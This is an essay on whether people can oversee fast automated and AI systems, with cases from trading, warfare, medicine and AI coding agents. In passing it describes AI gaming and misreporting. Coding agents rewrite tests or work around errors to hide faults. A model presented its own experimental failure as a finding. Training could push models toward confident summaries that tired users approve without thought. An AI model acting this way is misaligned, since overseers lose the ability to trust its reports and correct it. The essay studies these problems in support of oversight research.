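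At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

Nobody could have noticed, understood and acted within the steepest 15 seconds of the fall. But the selling program had been running for 13 minutes by then, and its owner could presumably have switched it off. It went on selling until about 2:51. People had time to stop it before the worst of the fall, but somebody would have had to realise that this order was contributing to it, which is Wiener's point about needing information as well as a working switch.

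### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to a missed step in a software update.

A technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On the eighth, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders, and Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

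Knight's staff could have known about the error before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails identifying it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. That account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

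Once the market opened, Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the system first and looking for the fault afterwards would have avoided most of the loss, but the SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

A simple automatic rule could have stopped the orders sooner than even a quick and well-instructed person. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

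### Market events faster than human reaction

Some market events end before anyone can react. In 2013 Neil Johnson and colleagues published a study of crashes and spikes in which a share price moves at least ten times in the same direction and changes by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us* reports that they found 18,520 such events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. The events became more frequent as their duration fell below human response times.

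*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used a similar definition and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, among 100 frequently traded US stocks each year. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in one airline's shares on a single day, during a surge of speculative buying. Without those 444, the count still nearly doubled, although only 81 of the stocks were the same in both years.

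These figures show that people cannot intervene in such events, but not that fast machines cause them. Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a brief shortage of orders waiting in the market, which lets even a small trade move the price a long way. Human traders can also create a shortage by cancelling orders. In 2007 and 2008, single large orders set off 60% of the events.

Markets have also gone through thousands of these events without collapsing. When people cannot act in time, the outcome depends on how much damage can happen before they do. A one-second jump of 1% in one stock costs a few traders some money, whereas the fault in Knight's system could keep adding to the firm's losses for as long as the system stayed connected.

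### Circuit breakers

The five-second stop in E-Mini trading was a circuit breaker, a rule that a machine applies when some measurement crosses a threshold. People set the rule in advance and so decide what counts as dangerous, as they would with a limit on Wiener's bottle factory. The halt also delays further harm, which gives people time to work out what is going on.

After the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price had changed by 10% within the previous five minutes. This gives traders time to check whether a price is an error. The E-Mini pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for that check, so it probably worked mainly by letting programs reset and new orders arrive.

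A circuit breaker has to measure the right thing. The market-wide breakers in place on 6 May 2010 did not trigger, although the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points. Knight had a rule against orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders. It was a poor defense against this fault anyway, because the problem was the number of orders, not their price. Similarly, a limit of 20 deletions a night would stop a coding agent that was wiping a disk, but not one that deleted a single irreplaceable folder or rewrote the tests.

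Pauses can also cause harm if many systems pause separately. During the Flash Crash, many trading firms' programs stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume, while others left the market. Sellers then found almost no buyers for some stocks. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had been a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000. Each pause protected the firm that made it but left the market with fewer buyers, a problem that halting trading for everyone avoids.

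### Too many changes to read

Oversight can fail even when nothing is urgent. A coding agent's changes may wait harmlessly in a drafts folder for weeks and still go unread because there are too many of them. Suppose a company's agents produce 600 changes a day. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each can read 40 a day, or about 7%. After a five-day week, 2,800 changes are still unread, enough to fill another 70 working days. To keep up, the company would need 15 reviewers, or one who spends 48 seconds on each change.

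A reviewer who reads a random sample of changes will probably find common faults but miss rare ones. If one change among 1,000 is bad and the reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of reading the bad one is 50/1,000, or 5%. If ten are bad, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 40%. To have a 95% chance of reading the one bad change in the first case, the reviewer must read 950 of the 1,000, and may still not recognise that it is bad.

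AI companies already face this problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's share was over 90% in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its Claude models write it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written about barely looking at raw code any more, and a colleague described having to ask one AI model to read another's work.

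Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence of how much AI-written code people read, which the share of code written by AI does not show. They studied public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period up to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code.

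These figures suggest that reviewers are not commenting less overall. About 2.8 times as much code, with 36% to 46% as many comments per line, gives 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of contributions, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code. Comments are also an imperfect measure, since better code needs fewer of them. The share of contributions that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, it fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

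### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, instead of relying on someone having read each change. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose and study a piece of research or software, which may be the product of hundreds of agent runs. At short notice, they then call in the people who directed it for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles an oral exam. Those people have to explain the design, how the software behaves and how it fails, without using AI to produce their answers. They do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

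If the contributors fail an audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything. The audits therefore work like a circuit breaker in a financial market, except that the trigger is lost understanding instead of a price change.

Because auditors look for a widespread loss of understanding, they can manage with a small sample. The number of randomly chosen audits n needed to find at least one failure with probability d, when a fraction f of all work would fail, is

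n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

No AI company has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. The audits would probably do little against a single hidden fault, because a team can understand its system well and still miss one bad line of code. They also take time from a company's most expensive staff, and a company that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. But they would address what went wrong at Knight, where people had the means to intervene but did not understand their software well enough to use them.

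### Maven and the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, helped them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the best-placed unit for each strike and generated possible plans of attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a person still orders the strike.

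A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds or less across the whole campaign, but reviewers could have had longer for each target. If 100 teams worked in parallel, each would have had 2.4 hours per target, and planners may have examined many targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small", but did not give a figure.

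One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The causes remain in dispute. Press reports that cite US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in March that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

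It is unclear whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that a reviewer had little reason to doubt the old record without comparing new images with older ones. Extra time might have helped such a reviewer, but only if it was spent comparing images. Military experts told Semafor that they did not know whether anyone had asked for a comparison. This type of error can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel.

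Pace probably matters more for errors that repeat. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what militaries already do. Suppose one target record in 1,000 contains the same error. At 1,000 strikes a day, the error causes one wrongful strike every day. At 50 strikes a day, it causes one every 20 days, which gives investigators a chance to find the error before the next wrongful strike.

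### What more time costs

Slowing a system down gives people more time to act, but they then lose some of what they wanted from it. A programmer who spent 30 seconds on each of the coding agent's 400 actions would have to stay up an extra three hours and 20 minutes. In trading and in war, the slower side may also lose to the faster one. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". But Feldstein argues that leaders have confused speed with victory. The campaign had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and by July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. At least some of the speed therefore seems to have achieved little.

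Making actions reversible is often less of a burden than slowing everything down. Keeping deleted files for a week, for example, takes only some storage. Reversing an action can be harder when other people are involved. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled all trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. Traders later told regulators that uncertainty about which trades would stand affected their willingness to trade. Some actions cannot be reversed at all, such as a missile strike or a message that the recipient has already read.

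For those actions, people can require the system to stop and wait for approval. A coding agent that needs approval at 1 a.m. may then sit idle until morning. A programmer can properly consider five requests from one night, but is likely to tire if there are 200 and start approving them without careful thought.

People can also concentrate their attention where mistakes would be worst. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes letting AI handle low-risk routine work alone, having people supervise medium-risk work, and leaving high-risk decisions to people. If 30 of the 600 daily changes affect payments, passwords or customer data, the reviewer can read all 30 and still have time for ten of the other 570. The reviewer is then certain to read any faulty change among the 30, but the chance of reading a faulty change elsewhere falls from about 7% to less than 2%.

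This works only if people can tell in advance which tasks are risky. At Knight, copying software to eight servers looked routine, and the company did not require a second technician to check it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole loss.

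## Whether overseers stay attentive and skilled

To prevent Knight's loss, a second technician would have had to pay attention and know what a correct installation looked like. Automation may weaken both abilities. When a machine takes over most of a job, its supervisors have less to do and get less practice, so they may be least prepared when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

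### The rare, hard cases

Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, and the operators have to do the rest. In a highly automated plant, that mostly means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the controls for years may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

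Operators need to know how the plant works to find a fault. People recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn it mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Many operators in 1983 had run plants by hand before automation arrived. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems relied on these operators' skills, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in programming if the people who now supervise coding agents learned the job by writing code and their successors do not.

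Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Operators responding to an alarm can't prepare this way, so a programmer who gets one at 3 a.m. may need much more than five minutes to work out what the agent has done.

Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer attend effectively to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect faults, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. A coding agent could similarly hide a failing disk by working around every error message.

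Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need an operator's help. If a system needs help only once in five years, many operators will have no experience of a real failure when one happens. Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and has few measurements, so it gives good reasons to expect skill and attention to decline but doesn't show by how much.

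### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, divides it into perceiving relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. An overseer of the coding agent has to not only see that it is about to delete a folder, but also realise that the folder holds the only copy of the customer records and foresee that they will be lost.

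Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot followed its settings, and the crew did not know which setting they were using.

Endsley calls the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. People who have let a machine do the work are slower or worse at taking over when it fails, and this can happen even when they are formally on the loop. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and observed what people did after it failed. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept.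 Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. On this account, an overseer who reads everything an agent does may still understand it less well than someone who had done the work.

### When the automation itself fails

Many later experiments varied how much of a task people handed over to automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect more automation to help while it works and hurt more when it breaks down. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

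Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and most used students as participants. Few reported the size of their effects in a comparable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

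Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people cope worse with a breakdown at each step up. All three pairs are in the opposite order, so τ is −1. If automation makes no difference, τ is 0. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
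| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. The evidence on breakdowns comes from half as many experiments, and the experiments on awareness and workload disagreed with one another. Tau uses only ranks, so it measures how consistently performance fell, but not by how much.

The trade-off was much sharper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that included this shift, the average τ was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, though not all six measured breakdowns. Coding agents can both choose actions and carry them out. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy for coding tools, from completing a line of code to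 starting maintenance work unprompted. From the fourth level up, the agent runs commands itself, and from the fifth, a person approves only the finished result or the general policy. If the laboratory finding applies to such agents, the people who supervise them are in the group that copes worst with a failure.

The finding that more automation makes people worse at handling failures may not carry over to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators followed procedures by hand or with three degrees of computer support. With more support, they handled failures no worse, and one measure of their awareness improved.

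In their reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer support kept working. They also objected that the awareness measure concerned which readings were important, not their current values, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

The point about the valve seems decisive for AI agents. A coding agent that is working properly may well help a programmer deal with a crashed server, but the nuclear experiment provides little evidence about a programmer whose agent is itself at fault, for instance because it has rewritten the tests. But Jamieson and Skraaning also object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may not predict how people will perform in a real control room. Wickens and colleagues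 concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and call the question open.

### Approving dangerous commands

Automation bias includes both accepting a machine's bad suggestions and overlooking problems because the machine gave no warning. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to stay alert to this tendency, but knowing about it may not help much on the two-hundredth request of the day. People who have to approve a system's actions again and again become less attentive, which is called approval fatigue.

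The most direct evidence about agents is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

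Fatigue accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals. If everyone had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 testers would have refused the command and 874 would still have approved it. Even when fresh, most testers apparently either did not read the requests closely or did not recognise the danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody showed the testers the same command on its own and asked whether it was safe.

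The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Still, the true catch rate could be well above the one in seven measured, and these approvals would not be a reliable safeguard.

Data from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user still approves 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they do think about some of its proposals. But by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to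 stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Doctors without their AI

A lost skill takes longer to recover from than fatigue, which may pass after a night's sleep. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

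A study compared 795 colonoscopies performed at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced AI with 648 performed there without AI in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be slight or large. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

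The study was observational, and other things may have changed when the centres introduced AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload may have contributed, since busier doctors may find less. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, nearly twice as many as before. Three months also seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, so they may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to flag things.

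Other evidence from the same field is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. Both learning and deskilling plausibly occur, since a doctor who looks for an adenoma before the machine marks it can learn from every mark, while one who waits for the marks gets little practice.

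### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, judge each step as an expert would, and keep track of a long plan. People cope by taking shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, they also practise less and lose the knowledge they need to recognize an unsafe shortcut.

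Training could also create a feedback loop. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success when training the next model. That model will then produce more summaries of this kind, which are easier to approve without thinking, even if nobody intends this.

Some steps of the argument have good evidence. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention. For the claim about shortcuts, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, an assumption that fails when an agent rewrites the tests.

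The evidence for a lasting loss of ability comes from other kinds of work. Besides the colonoscopy study, Mitchell and colleagues rely on a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, and on users' reports that they find it hard to concentrate. Weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show that people have become less able to do it, since using a calculator presumably also involves less brain activity than doing long division. The doctors and essay writers were also using a tool for part of their own work, not overseeing an agent.

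Researchers could test the claim directly by measuring how well programmers find planted faults, having some supervise agents for several months while others write code by hand, and then measuring again. There would be plenty of participants, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. There is already fairly direct evidence that people supervising agents become less attentive within a session, but until such a study is done, the claim that they lose skill over months remains a reasonable extrapolation.

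The feedback loop is more speculative still, and Mitchell and colleagues call it potential. It depends on developers training models on users' approvals without checking whether the approved actions were good. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they believe further weakens human correction. But this change should also weaken the loop, because approvals from tired users would have less influence on the next model.

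Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned not to trust every search engine result. A search engine only returns results to evaluate, they argue, whereas with an agent, people have to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Usage data can partly show whether people adapt.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

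Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

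Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand (in the loop), while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop). This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that people gradually stop supervising altogether.

But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. New users can stop the agent by refusing a request for approval, so they have less need to interrupt it. Turns may also become longer when the agent doesn't have to ask for approval. If experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as new users' turns, they interrupt less often per action. And people who are still using Claude Code after 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more interested from the start.

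Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were mostly directing the agent's work. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the common reasons. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

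Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervention counts therefore can't show whether overseers are staying attentive and skilled. It matters more whether people step in when the agent is about to do something harmful, and measuring that requires a test with known right answers.

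One pattern in the same data fits Bainbridge's account better. Among companies that build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Whatever the reason, people were less involved where a mistake would be harder to spot. The agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help an overseer who isn't watching closely, but only with problems the agent has recognised.

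The August experiment is newer and does have a right answer, but it tested approvals, not interruptions. It shows that little may be lost by giving up approvals, because people weren't catching much with them. It doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have skipped routine approval requests by default, so many more people now supervise this way. They can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion that takes less than a second is over before they can react.

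### Which remedies anyone has tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and recommend combining several. Deliberate friction has some of the best experimental support. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people made decisions with help from an AI. Designs that made them think first, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so companies competing for users have a reason not to adopt them. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, since Anthropic's permission requests were a form of friction too and users learned to click through them.

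Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may work better, since users reject plans far more often than single commands. But some of those rejections will be matters of taste, and a user who approves a plan has checked only what the agent says it will do. The remaining commands still need some check, and in Anthropic's experiment an automatic one blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw, far more than the testers did. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the drawback is that overseers then rarely see a dangerous command, because they see only those the check has missed.

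A company can also plant errors for overseers to catch, as airports do when a computer adds an image of a weapon to an X-ray of a bag. The company could use the results to measure how attentive its overseers are and send them on a break when they miss too many. Researchers have studied how well this method measures performance in airports. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. This danger seems smaller if the system reveals each planted error as soon as the overseer responds, so that nobody blames the agent for it.

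Rest and rotation are more limited remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite laboratory work on how breaks affect vigilance, and airlines already limit pilots' hours. But when people approve an agent's commands, rest could presumably at best restore their performance to its level early in a session, when they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

The evidence for better displays is weaker than their popularity suggests. The 2014 meta-analysis found no evidence that the type of display changed how people coped with a breakdown, although 18 experiments were too few to rule out an effect. Bainbridge doubted that operators would watch even a well-designed display if the computer hardly ever failed.

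Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. It is unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish centres still performed 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half of the procedures without it was not enough to prevent the fall.

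A programmer who spends one day a week writing code without an agent would get less practice than that. And this remedy can only maintain skills people already have. It does little for someone who has always left the coding to an agent, or for an expert whose agent produces work no person could have done.

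## Whether people can judge work they could not do

An overseer may be able to judge work without being able to do it, because checking is often easier than doing. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, someone trying the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever found the answer or know how they found it.

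This check is easy because the answer contains everything needed to confirm it. Reports of faults are often easy to check for the same reason, since one input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug. But an overseer usually wants to know that nothing is wrong, which is harder to confirm because a program that handles a thousand inputs may still crash on another. How much easier it is to check work than to do it therefore depends heavily on the kind of work.

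### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is the best case, because a computer can check theorems and proofs written in the programming language Lean. Somebody states a theorem, and a person or an AI model supplies a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic, rejecting the proof if any step fails. People have to trust the kernel but not the proof, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture. Nobody has to follow the argument, so people can rely on a proof of a million lines as much as on one of ten. That helps with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

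In 2026, AI models began to write long proofs of this kind. In a March talk, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input (de Moura, 2026). In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used one of the company's models to write a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, assuming only the axioms of mathematics. Some of the code was horrible to read, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

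People still have to check that the theorem means what they intended. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that a sorting program works, and writes this requirement:

```
for every list x, the items of sort(x) are in ascending order
```

A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that sort(x) contain the same items as x. A theorem can also be true only because it covers no cases. For example, every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2.

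Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. The full requirement for sorting takes two lines, however long the program is. But the reader still needs expertise, because a statement in research mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, and one wrong definition can change what the statement means. Wiener's worry that a machine may be given a "colorful imitation" of the real purpose therefore applies to theorems too.

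### Large code changes

Now suppose the coding agent hands over a 3,000-line change to the way a company takes payments. The tests cover only a sample of what the new code can do. A proof could cover everything, as it did for zlib. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a method that works for all programs. But someone has to state what to prove. The single requirement that decompressing a compressed file returns the original covers most of what users want from compression. A payment system has to handle refunds, taxes, exchange rates and customers who press the pay button twice, and the company may never have written down what should happen in every case.

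Without a proof, the programmer has to read the code, which would be difficult even with unlimited time. A change with 50 functions has 1,225 pairs that might interact badly, even if each function looks fine on its own. To be confident that nothing is wrong, the programmer has to understand the code nearly as well as somebody who could have written it, so checking the code is not much easier than writing it.

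### Long-term policy advice

Policy advice is even harder to judge. Suppose a city asks an AI model how to protect itself from flooding over the next 50 years, and the model recommends moving two districts inland instead of building a sea wall. Officials can check the model's arithmetic, its sources and the current height of the tides, but not its main claim that moving the districts would work better than building the wall. The city will see the result of at most one of these options, and most of the officials will retire before that result is known.

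People who can't judge a model's recommendations might rely on its track record instead. Suppose they want to distinguish a good model, whose recommendations work out 70% of the time, from a useless one, whose recommendations work out 50% of the time. If they accept a 5% chance of approving the useless model and want an 80% chance of recognising the good one, they need about 37 results. A model that makes three recommendations a year, each of which takes ten years to play out, would need about 22 years to produce that many, and its developer would presumably have replaced it long before then.

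The closest evidence comes from open-ended research tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, graded models on its own regular work by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's researchers, who plan such experiments themselves, recognised the mistake. A reader without that experience would have seen what looked like a clear result.

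### Dividing a task into parts

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise systems whose work they could not check alone, and usually involve AI assistance. One simple method is to let people consult the AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot's help did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working without help.

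This advantage may not last. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalyzes earlier optimistic results, which probably depended partly on people knowing things the models did not. In its own experiments, simple oversight methods had no overall advantage. People who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

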